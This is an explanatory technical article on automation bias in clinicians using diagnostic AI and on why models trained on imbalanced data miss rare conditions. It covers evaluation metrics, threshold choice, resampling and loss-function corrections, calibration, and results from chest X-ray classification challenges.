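# Automation bias and dataset imbalance in diagnostic AI, and whether explanations reduce the errors they cause

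## Diagnostic AI, its errors and how they are measured

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a patient's images, test results or records to estimate whether the patient has a particular condition. In most uses, a clinician considers the software's output alongside the patient's data and then decides. The software tends to be wrong more often about conditions that had few examples in its training data. The clinician can then accept the wrong output, even when other evidence they can see contradicts it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, a name that comes from research on aircraft cockpits.

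### From an X-ray to a decision

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and her X-ray shows faint signs of pneumomediastinum, an uncommon condition in which air leaks into the space between the lungs. The hospital's software runs the image through a model, a mathematical function whose settings the developers adjusted using a large collection of X-rays with known findings. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each condition it was built to detect. In this invented case, it returns 0.71 for an enlarged heart and 0.08 for pneumomediastinum.

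The software then compares each score with a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, according to how much worse it is to miss the condition than to treat someone who does not have it. Its running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a cancer patient needed. Clinicians from several countries put reasonable thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40%, so two hospitals could use the same model and miss quite different numbers of cancers.

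If the X-ray software uses a threshold of 0.20 for pneumomediastinum, it does not display the condition when the model's score is 0.08. If the patient has the condition, this is the first error, a false negative by the model. One possible cause is class imbalance, which means that the training set has far more examples of some conditions than of others.

The screen now lists only an enlarged heart, and the radiologist reads the image with that list beside it and writes her report. The air is still visible in the image. If she would have spotted it on her own but overlooks it because the software did not mark it, she has made the second error. The same error occurs when the model flags pneumonia that isn't there and a radiologist who had thought the lungs were clear reports it.

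Many systems add an explanation at the display step. An explanation is information meant to show why the model gave its output, such as colour over the parts of the image that most influenced the score. People expected that clinicians who could see the reasons for an output would be able to judge them, and so follow the model's advice only when it was good.

### Measuring the model

Once a threshold is set, every patient falls into one of four groups: correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly cleared or missed. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of these women and missed 20. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, was therefore 95%, and its false negative rate, the share it misses, was 5%. The model cleared 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours, so its specificity,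 the share of people without the condition whom it clears, was 64%.

Those figures take the true diagnosis as given, but nobody knows it yet when the result appears. A clinician with a positive result needs the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. For ADNEX it was 414 out of 578, or 72%. Machine learning papers often use other terms. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, lists recall as a synonym of sensitivity and precision as a synonym of positive predictive value.

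Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX data had cancer, because all of them already had a tumour and a date for surgery. Few diagnostic tools work with odds like that. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}$$

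Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and let it read 100,000 X-rays.

| Prevalence | People with the condition | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The model is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a clinician who accepted every flag would be wrong more than 98 times in 100. Negative results become more reliable as prevalence falls. In the bottom row 99.99% of them are correct, but software that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%. Its accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, would also be 99.9%. For a rare condition, only the false negative rate among the people who have it shows whether a model has learned to ignore it.

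All these numbers change when the threshold moves, so researchers also use measures that cover every threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91.

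Average precision also measures ranking, but from the top of the list down. Researchers sort the patients from highest to lowest score, calculate the precision at each patient who truly has the condition, counting only that patient and those ranked higher, and average the results. If the three true cases are at ranks 1, 3 and 10, the values are 1, 2/3 and 3/10, and the average precision is about 0.66. When a model covers many conditions, researchers often take the mean over conditions (mAP), which gives rare and common conditions equal weight.

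There is a widespread belief that average precision, or the area under the precision-recall curve that it approximates (AUPRC), is the better measure when a condition is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that the general claim is false. Let $t$ run over the scores of the patients who have the condition, and let FPR($t$) be the share of healthy patients who score above $t$. Then

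$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{healthy})\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

Apart from the fixed share of healthy patients, the two formulas differ only in the denominator on the right. It is small when $t$ is high, so average precision gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking. Correcting a mistake among the high scores therefore raises average precision more than correcting one among the low scores, whereas either correction raises AUROC by the same amount. McDermott and colleagues point out that where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, a measure ought to favour corrections among the low scores. The patient with pneumomediastinum and a score of 0.08 is such a case. Van Calster and colleagues likewise reject the claim that AUROC is misleading for rare conditions,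 but add that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful.

Average precision is still useful because, unlike AUROC, it reflects how many false alarms a clinician has to work through for each true case, which is more than 50 in the bottom row of the table. But average precision also depends on prevalence, so a score of 0.3 may be poor for a common finding and very good for a rare one.

Neither score depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% probability of having a condition, about 20% have it. Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more cancers in their data than ADNEX had predicted, despite its good AUROC. A poorly calibrated model can even rank patients with a rare condition quite well and never flag one of them. In Van Calster and colleagues' extreme example, every ADNEX probability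 is divided by 100. The ranking, the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve stay the same, but no woman reaches the 10% threshold, so the model misses every cancer.

### Automation bias

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) credit the phrase "automation bias" to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers, who studied pilots in simulated flights in the 1990s. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts that output. Linda Skitka, a member of the same group, then ran the experiment that established the terminology.

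*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on that work, describes 80 students who tracked a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction another six times.

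Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. These are omission errors, in which a person misses something because the automation did not flag it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted each one. These are commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. Only one student with the aid resisted all six instructions. The 65% has no comparison group because students without the aid had no such instructions.

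The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Blind faith in the aid therefore does not explain these results well. Professional pilots behaved similarly on a simulated flight, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

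Students who had the aid also responded correctly to more of the 100 events on average, 88.67 compared with 83.68 for those without it. A researcher who looked only at these totals would have seen the improvement but missed the new errors.

The same two errors occurred with older medical software, such as programs that interpret heart tracings or mark suspicious areas on mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues studied the mammogram programs. The designers intended the marks only as reminders to look again, and left the reader to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Used this way, the software might help a reader catch a cancer but should never cause a reader to miss one. In practice it reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, including readers who said they distrusted it. So it is safer to define automation bias by what people do than by how much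 they trust the machine.

People can also make the opposite error, underreliance, which means giving correct AI advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. The older literature calls this disuse. Underreliance matters for judging any remedy, because making clinicians suspicious of every output would reduce commission errors but also lead them to discount correct advice.

### Counting it

The cleanest way to measure automation bias in a clinic or laboratory is to have clinicians answer before and after seeing the advice, then count the correct answers that they changed to wrong ones. Goddard (2012) calls such a change a negative consultation in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis with a systematic review of 74 studies. In the four studies that recorded negative consultations, they occurred in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of the four, Friedman and colleagues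 (1999) tested two programs that suggest diagnoses. Doctors gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost one in 6%.

A looser method compares error rates after wrong advice with those of clinicians who had no advice. Goddard pooled four such studies. Clinicians given wrong advice erred in 231 of 427 decisions, and those without advice erred in 172 of 407 (42%). The pooled risk of error was 26% higher with wrong advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Counting all 231 errors as automation bias would therefore include many that clinicians would have made anyway.

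A fall in accuracy alone is an even looser measure of automation bias. Accuracy can also drop because the cases are hard or because sorting through false prompts takes time and attention. Alberdi and colleagues found signs that readers could do worse with computer support even on cases where the software's output was right, which can't be explained by following wrong advice.

Asking clinicians for an answer both before and after they see the AI's output can undercount the omission errors that occur in ordinary work, because having to commit to an answer first may make them look harder than they would with the output on screen from the start. The percentages also need careful interpretation because they are usually calculated over all cases, including those where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone.

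In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, before and after seeing advice that was wrong in a random 30% of cases. Correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, and the doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases. But the advice was wrong in only 156 of the 520 cases, and the doctors would have started out right in about half of those. If all the harmful switches followed wrong advice, the doctors gave up roughly a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. The same arithmetic suggests that they corrected a little under 40% of their initial mistakes when the advice was right. By these rough estimates from a small study, the doctors followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice.

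## Why a model trained on imbalanced data misses rare conditions

A model can give a rare condition a low score because the condition is improbable to begin with, because the model had too few cases to learn from, or because the training labels left the condition out. Papers on class imbalance often treat these causes as one problem, although moving the decision threshold can fully correct for the first and does nothing for the second.

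### The prior

Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the probability that a patient has a condition is simply its prevalence. Statisticians call this starting probability the prior. Bayes' rule shows how evidence changes it:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

Odds are the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it. The likelihood ratio is how common the evidence is among people with the condition divided by how common it is among people without it.

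Suppose an X-ray shows strong evidence of a condition, with a likelihood ratio of 200. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. If the developers had trained the model on equal numbers of people with and without the condition, the prior odds would have been 1 to 1 and the posterior odds 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5% for the same image. Doctors can pick up a distorted prior in the same way. The blog post *Class imbalance* (2023) points out that medical training has to over-represent unusual conditions, and that new doctors proverbially diagnose them too often.

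If the prevalence really is 0.1%, 17% is the correct probability for this patient. The software misses the patient only if its threshold is above 17%, and the usual default is 50%. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated data in which 1% of patients had the condition. At a threshold of 50%, the median sensitivity of the uncorrected models was 0%.

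A better threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let $p$ be the patient's probability of having the condition, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and not flagging has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the software flags the patient whose probability of having the condition is 17%.

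Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also tried this on real data from 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of them malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, a simple model trained on the uncorrected data found 31% of the cancers in the test set. With the threshold lowered to 19.2%, the proportion of training cases that were cancer, the same model found roughly 70%, but its specificity fell from 96% to about 75%.

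### Scarcity

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's settings to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The standard choice is the average cross-entropy over $N$ patients,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ has the condition and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the model's probability.

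In a training set of 100,000 X-rays, 100 might show a rare condition. A model that starts by giving every X-ray a 0.5 probability of showing the condition has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.693. If it lowers that probability to 0.001 for every X-ray, the loss drops to 0.008. The model can therefore remove almost 99% of its initial loss without learning to distinguish X-rays that show the condition from those that don't.

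The gradient determines how each training step changes the settings, and each patient contributes to it in proportion to $p_i - y_i$. Once the model has learned only how common each condition is, the contributions for the rare condition have a total size of about 200, compared with 32,000 for a condition that 20% of patients have. Chest X-ray models generally use one network for all conditions, so the common condition has far more influence on the visual features the network learns. Rare cases also appear in few training batches. Sulake (2026), in *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, trained networks on eight images at a time. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about one such batch in 125 would contain a case.

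Giving the rare cases more influence would not fully solve this, because a handful of patients cannot show how varied a disease is. Suppose a condition looks atypical in one patient in 20. A training set with 20 cases then has a 36% chance of containing no atypical case. A model trained on it may rank an atypical patient below thousands of healthy people. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch that patient would also flag all of those healthy people.

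Ranking patients by the model's score helps tell the two causes apart. If patients with the condition rank near the top but the model flags none of them, the threshold is too high for such a rare condition. If they rank among the healthy patients, the model has not learned to recognize the condition, or the labels were bad.

### Missing and wrong labels

Developers label each training image with a 1 or a 0 for every condition on a list. If a condition is not on the list, an image that shows only that condition gets a 0 for every listed condition, and the model learns to treat signs of that condition as normal. The rarest conditions are the most likely to be missing from the list. *MONICA* (2024), a comparison of more than 30 training methods on 12 medical image collections, includes a set of eye photographs in which all diseases with ten or fewer images share one class called "OTHER". A model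 trained on those labels can at best report that something unusual is present.

Labels can also be wrong for conditions that are on the list. CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, marks some findings as uncertain, and *MONICA* converts all of those to negatives for convenience. Many large collections get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the software may miss a finding if the report omits it or describes it in unfamiliar words. CXR-LT, a competition series on classifying common and rare findings in chest X-rays, supplied an automatically labelled training set in 2026. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026), which describes the winning entry, names missing annotations for rare findings as one of the main difficulties.

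The harm from wrong labels in the training data depends on which cases are mislabeled. If a random 40% of true cases are labeled negative, even a perfect model will learn probabilities that are 40% too low. It will still rank patients correctly, so lowering the threshold for a positive result corrects the problem. But if the mislabeled cases are mostly patients with faint signs, the model learns to associate faint signs with health, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

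Wrong positive labels matter more as a condition gets rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a labelling program that wrongly marks one healthy person in 1,000 as having the condition produces about as many false cases as there are true ones. Test sets labelled the same way hide the program's errors, because a model that reproduces them scores well.

### Corrections that change the prior

Choosing a threshold from the costs acts only on the prior, and it needs no retraining. Logit adjustment is closely related. A network that has to pick one condition normally picks the one with the highest raw score, or logit, $z_c$. Logit adjustment picks the condition with the highest value of

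$$z_c - \tau \log \pi_c$$

where $\pi_c$ is the condition's share of the training examples and $\tau$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Because $\log \pi_c$ is a large negative number for a rare condition, subtracting it raises the score. With two classes and $\tau = 1$, this is the same as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to the prevalence in the training data, as van den Goorbergh and colleagues did. Developers can also add $\tau \log \pi_c$ to the scores during training and drop it afterwards. The network then has to give rare conditions higher scores to overcome the handicap.

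Resampling changes the training set. Random undersampling discards people without the condition, usually until the two groups are equal. Random oversampling repeats people who have it. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial patients. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, give its rule as

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i)$$

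where $x_i$ is a patient with the condition, $x_j$ is one of the five most similar patients who also have it, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the two patients are 40 and 60 years old and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the artificial patient is 45, and every other measurement is also a quarter of the way across.

Oversampling gives rare cases more weight in the gradient, but it adds no information about the disease. Each artificial patient it creates lies between two real ones, so a presentation missing from the original data stays missing. Undersampling discards data, which makes the scarcity worse. In one simulation by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, it left about 25 patients with the condition and 25 without to fit a model with 24 predictors, and the standard fitting procedure often failed.

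Resampling has also led many researchers to overestimate their models. If they resample before setting the test patients aside, copies and blends of those patients end up in the training data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE make this mistake. They cite an investigation of preterm birth research, where more than 20 studies had reported near-perfect scores. Those scores fell sharply when the investigators split the data before oversampling.

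X-rays often show several findings at once, so developers can't simply balance one condition against the rest. The winning CXR-LT entry repeated images according to their rarest finding. For a finding with frequency $f_c$, the number of repeats was

$$r(c) = \max\!\left(1, \sqrt{T/f_c}\right)$$

up to a fixed maximum, where $T$ is a chosen frequency. If $T$ were 1%, an image with a finding that occurs in one X-ray in 10,000 would appear ten times, far fewer than full balance would require.

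Class weights have much the same effect as resampling, without changing the data. Developers multiply the cross-entropy term for patients with the condition, $y_i \log p_i$, by a weight $w$. A model flexible enough to fit the data well then produces odds that are $w$ times the true odds. With $w = 50$ and a threshold of 0.5, it flags the same patients as an unweighted model with a threshold of 1/51. Developers could therefore correct for the condition's rarity after training by lowering the threshold. The best reason to do it during training is that real networks have limited data, and the weights may change which features they learn.

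### Corrections aimed at what the network learns

Some weights apply to a whole condition, including the patients who don't have it. They make the network attend more to that condition without changing its prior. The winning CXR-LT entry set these weights with

$$w_c \propto \left(\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,n_c}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples, $\beta$ was 0.9999 and $\alpha$ controls the strength. The idea is that each further example of a common condition adds less new information. With $\alpha = 1$, a condition with 100 examples gets about 100 times the weight of one with 100,000. Weights in simple inverse proportion to the counts would differ by a factor of 1,000, which can make training unstable.

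Focal loss reduces the influence of easy examples, whichever condition they belong to. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss for one example is

$$-(1-p_t)^{\gamma} \log p_t$$

With $\gamma = 2$, focal loss applies a multiplier of 0.0001 to the loss from a healthy patient to whom the model gives a 1% probability of disease, and 0.85 to the loss from the patient with pneumomediastinum and a score of 0.08. This reduces how much the many easy negatives dominate training. But a mislabelled image also looks like a hard example, so focal loss can magnify labelling errors.

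Asymmetric loss treats the two labels differently. For patients with and without the condition, respectively, the losses are

$$L_+ = -(1-p)^{\gamma_+}\log p, \qquad L_- = -\,p_m^{\,\gamma_-}\log(1-p_m), \qquad p_m = \max(p-m,\,0)$$

Setting $\gamma_-$ higher than $\gamma_+$ reduces the contribution of easy negatives while preserving that of positives, and the shift $m$ removes the easiest negatives from the loss. Sulake got very poor results with $\gamma_+ = 0$ and $\gamma_- = 4$, and attributes them to these settings suppressing what the network learned from positive cases. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the formula, which does not reduce the weight of positives when $\gamma_+ = 0$.

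LDAM, or label-distribution-aware margin loss, tackles scarcity more directly. During training it subtracts a margin from the score of the correct class:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{\,z_k - (z_y - \Delta_y)}\Big), \qquad \Delta_y = \frac{C}{n_y^{1/4}}$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $n_y$ is its number of examples and $C$ is a constant. A condition with 100 examples gets a margin about three times as large as one with 10,000. The network must therefore separate rare cases from the rest by a wider gap, which leaves some room for new patients who differ a little from the few it was trained on. Developers often combine LDAM with deferred re-weighting, which weights all classes equally at first and gives rare ones larger weights later. Sulake switched after 60% of training so that the network could learn general features before the rare cases gained influence.

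Classifier retraining makes the same separation more strictly. Developers first train the whole network on the imbalanced data. They then freeze the layers that turn an image into features, reset the final layer that turns features into scores, and train only that layer on class-balanced samples. According to Intharah and colleagues, research on networks with many rare classes suggests that features learned without rebalancing are at least as good as those learned with it. If so, retraining mostly corrects the prior, and it cannot recover a visual sign that the frozen layers never learned to extract.

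None of these methods corrects the labels. For that, someone has to look at the images again or extend the list of conditions.

### What rebalancing does to probabilities

Full balancing multiplies the odds of a condition by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is its true prevalence. A clinician would see 99.5% for the patient whose real probability is 17%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this overestimation with the calibration intercept, the average amount by which a model's log-odds need to change to match what happened. Zero is ideal, and negative values mean the model overestimates risk. Their results are close to those expected from this formula.

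| Patients with the condition | Balancing multiplies the odds by | Predicted intercept | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 9 | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 99 | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

Models trained on the uncorrected data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the median AUROC. In the ovarian data, balancing gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as moving the threshold, but it inflated the predicted probabilities, which made the models less useful. If doctors had used the balanced models to treat every woman with a predicted risk above 30%, the harm from unnecessary treatment would have outweighed the benefit.

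When a method changes only the prior, a formula can reverse the damage. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives it as

$$p_{\text{corr}} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,s}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{true}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}, \quad s = \frac{1-\pi_{\text{true}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

The correction turns the 99.5% back into 17%. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, by Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, derives such a correction for random under- and oversampling. This correction generally improved calibration in simulations and in stroke trial data without changing the AUROC.

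Later studies tested whether the harm extends beyond the simple regression models that van den Goorbergh and colleagues used. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. The largest change in median AUROC after resampling was −0.01, and the probabilities became less accurate overall. In one dataset, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, so balancing should shift the calibration intercept by about −3.2, and random oversampling moved it from −0.20 to −3.27. The one clear gain in AUROC, from 0.88 to 0.91, came from undersampling a set of 3.7 million blood glucose measurements, where there was plenty of data to discard, but calibration got much worse there too.

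The results are less uniform for some flexible algorithms. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated six algorithms and found that balancing improved the AUROC of two of them, support vector machines and random forests, when 2% of patients had the condition. Random forests also often stayed well calibrated after random oversampling, but not when the researchers repeated the test on intensive care records. Liu found that SMOTE did only slight damage to two algorithms built from decision trees, and that the prior formula didn't help with either. Liu suggests that SMOTE changes what the cases look like as well as how common they are. Alternatively, these models may never have fully learned the artificial prior, so the formula would be correcting for a shift that mostly hadn't occurred.

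*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* is more favourable to resampling. It reports higher recall in every algorithm tested and argues that a poorly calibrated model can still be useful if clinicians only need to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. That is reasonable, but lowering the classification threshold also raises recall and leaves the probabilities intact.

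Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that imbalance "is not a problem in itself". This is well supported as a statement about the prior, but their models had at most 24 predictors, and the other clinical studies also used tabular data. An image network can have tens of millions of parameters and only a few dozen cases of a condition, so these studies can't rule out that rebalancing helps it learn. Sulake's networks provide a little evidence on calibration. Classifier retraining raised one network's calibration error from 0.53 to 0.89. But another network, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, also had an error of 0.89, which is implausibly high for an uncorrected model, so the numbers may reflect an unusual way of calculating the error.

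Developers who rebalance their data can recalibrate the model afterwards by fitting a curve that maps its scores to observed frequencies in patients held out from training. Carriero and colleagues found that this didn't always correct the miscalibration, whereas Liu found that it did. The difference may lie in the method, since Carriero and colleagues only shifted all the log-odds by a constant, while Liu also allowed the shape of the curve to change. Liu's recalibrated SMOTE models had an average AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.850 for models that had never been resampled, so resampling and recalibrating didn't improve how well the models ranked patients. Recalibration also uses up scarce cases. The most imbalanced dataset had only 34 cases in all, and Liu set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration, which left about eight cases to fit the curve.

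## How much worse rare conditions are detected, and what corrections achieve

### Common and rare findings on chest X-rays

Competitors in the 2026 round of CXR-LT applied many of these corrections to chest X-rays. The organisers gave them 142,928 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels for 30 findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*). The organisers then tested the entries on 1,400 other PadChest images whose labels radiologists had reviewed, so an entry couldn't score well just by reproducing the software's mistakes. A few of the 30 findings are not diseases, including catheters and a label for normal images.

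The best entry reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.585. The table shows the mAP of six leading entries, grouped by how common the findings were.

| Rank | Normal | Common (over 10%) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (0.1–1%) | Very rare (under 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
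| 4 | 0.852 | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.796 | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.780 | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

All six entries scored much lower on medium-frequency findings than on common ones, but the winning entry did better on very rare findings than on common ones. This contradicts Dong and colleagues' conclusion that performance falls consistently as findings become rarer.

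The very rare band contains only six findings, including hydropneumothorax, a mixture of air and fluid around the lung. The winner's average precision for hydropneumothorax was 1.000, another entry's was 0.167, and the other four entries scored 0.013 or below. If a test set contains a single true case, average precision is one divided by that case's rank. These scores are what one would expect if the test set had one hydropneumothorax image, which the winner ranked first, another entry ranked sixth, and the rest ranked below seventieth.

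Almost all of the winner's lead comes from these six findings. On the other 24, the top two entries had nearly the same mean, 0.525 and 0.522. The published confidence intervals can't show how fragile the lead is, because resampling the same few patients doesn't test how a model would do on different ones.

The table also exaggerates the gap between common and rare findings. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.2 for a finding present in 20% of images, but only 0.005 for one present in 0.5%. Relative to chance, the winner's 0.468 on rare findings is better than its 0.734 on common ones. The lower score still matters to clinicians, who would have to review more false alarms for each true case.

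How distinctive a finding looks may matter as much as how common it is. The winner scored 0.95 for azygos lobe, a very rare variant in lung shape, and 0.90 for the traces of surgery through the breastbone, but only 0.13 for masses. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) also reports large differences between the tail classes of the 2024 competition. Its model had an AUROC of only 0.56 for infiltration, possibly because infiltration resembles pneumonia and other conditions.

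### Good rankings, poor decisions

The winner's mean AUROC was 0.926, but its mean recall was 0.296, so on average it missed 70% of the images that showed a given finding. AUROC depends only on how images are ranked, so an image with the finding can rank above 93% of those without it and still score well below the fixed threshold that Dong and colleagues used for recall. The third-placed entry had a lower AUROC (0.883) but a higher recall (0.505), and it raised more false alarms. Sulake's entry, in fifth place, had an AUROC of 0.859 and a recall of 0.061.

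The winner's recall fell from 0.296 to 0.194 when the organisers shifted and rescaled the test images by 10% and added noise to about half of them.

The calibration results are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues list a calibration error of 0.920 for the winner. This error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model with an error that large would have to score nearly every absent finding close to 1. It would then flag almost everything, but the winner missed 70% of cases. The column may hold one minus the error, which the paper's charts plot, or the calculation may be faulty. Poor calibration would not be surprising, since most of these teams trained with losses that distort the probabilities.

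Sulake also compared corrections one at a time on development data. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with LDAM and deferred re-weighting raised one network's mAP from 0.325 to 0.424, but its F1, a score that combines precision and recall at the threshold, fell from 0.322 to 0.268. Retraining the final layer of a different network raised mAP from 0.486 to 0.504 and lowered F1 from 0.308 to 0.255. Both corrections improved the ranking, but a hospital that left the threshold unchanged would have received worse decisions. Choosing a larger, more modern network helped about as much as changing the loss. The best single network reached 0.522 in development, but the submitted entry scored 0.395 on the official test, which Sulake attributes partly to overfitting.

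### Findings without any training labels

In a second task, competitors had to detect six findings that had no labels in training: adenopathy, bulla, goitre, infarction, osteopenia and scoliosis. This imitates a hospital where patients have conditions that the developers did not train the model to detect. The winning entry used a vision-language model, which learns from pairs of images and text to place both in a shared mathematical space. Developers can then describe a new finding in words and rank X-rays by how closely they match the description.

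The winner's mAP was 0.432, and the other two entries that the paper describes reached 0.311 and 0.224. These scores overstate performance because every test image showed at least one of the six findings, and 273 of the 384 images showed scoliosis. A random ranking would get an average precision of about 0.71 for scoliosis and an mAP of about 0.17. The winner ranked bullae and goitres fairly well, with average precisions of 0.640 and 0.617, but scored 0.023 for infarction, which had only three cases. Its recall over all six findings was 0.102.

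All three entries did better on the 79 images from the US National Institutes of Health than on the 305 from PadChest. This is weak evidence that the models work well in new hospitals, because the organisers had searched the American reports for the six findings and kept only images in which radiologists confirmed one. That probably left out many of the subtle cases.

### What lower thresholds recover

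If low recall comes from a badly placed threshold, moving it should find many of the missed patients. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, tested this on two collections. The VinDr-CXR test set has 1,500 images, with only 56 positive labels for its five tail classes. The test set of MIMIC-CXR, an American collection, has 78,946 images, with 2,889 positive labels for 13 tail classes.

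The researchers trained one type of network with several loss functions. They normally set each finding's threshold to maximise F1 on validation data. For the final version, they kept the trained model but reset the thresholds for tail classes to give the highest recall in the worst-served patient group while keeping precision at or above 5%.

| Tail false negative rate | VinDr-CXR | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
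| Ordinary cross-entropy, F1 thresholds | 0.665 | 0.859 |
| Asymmetric loss with extra weight for rare findings in small patient groups, F1 thresholds | 0.471 | 0.866 |
| Same weighted model, new tail thresholds | 0.269 | 0.741 |

On VinDr-CXR, weighting and thresholds together cut the false negative rate from 0.665 to 0.269, with each contributing about half. On MIMIC-CXR, all of the improvement came from the thresholds. An ordinary cross-entropy model with the new thresholds had a false negative rate of 0.773, close to the weighted model's 0.741. Asymmetric loss without the extra weights did slightly better than either, at 0.731.

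The VinDr-CXR result is imprecise because there were few cases. The 95% confidence interval for the final false negative rate runs from 0.08 to 0.40, but it doesn't overlap the starting rate's interval of 0.51 to 0.82. Most of the benefit of the new thresholds came from three findings. The false negative rate fell from 0.895 to 0.158 for calcification but hardly changed for pneumothorax.

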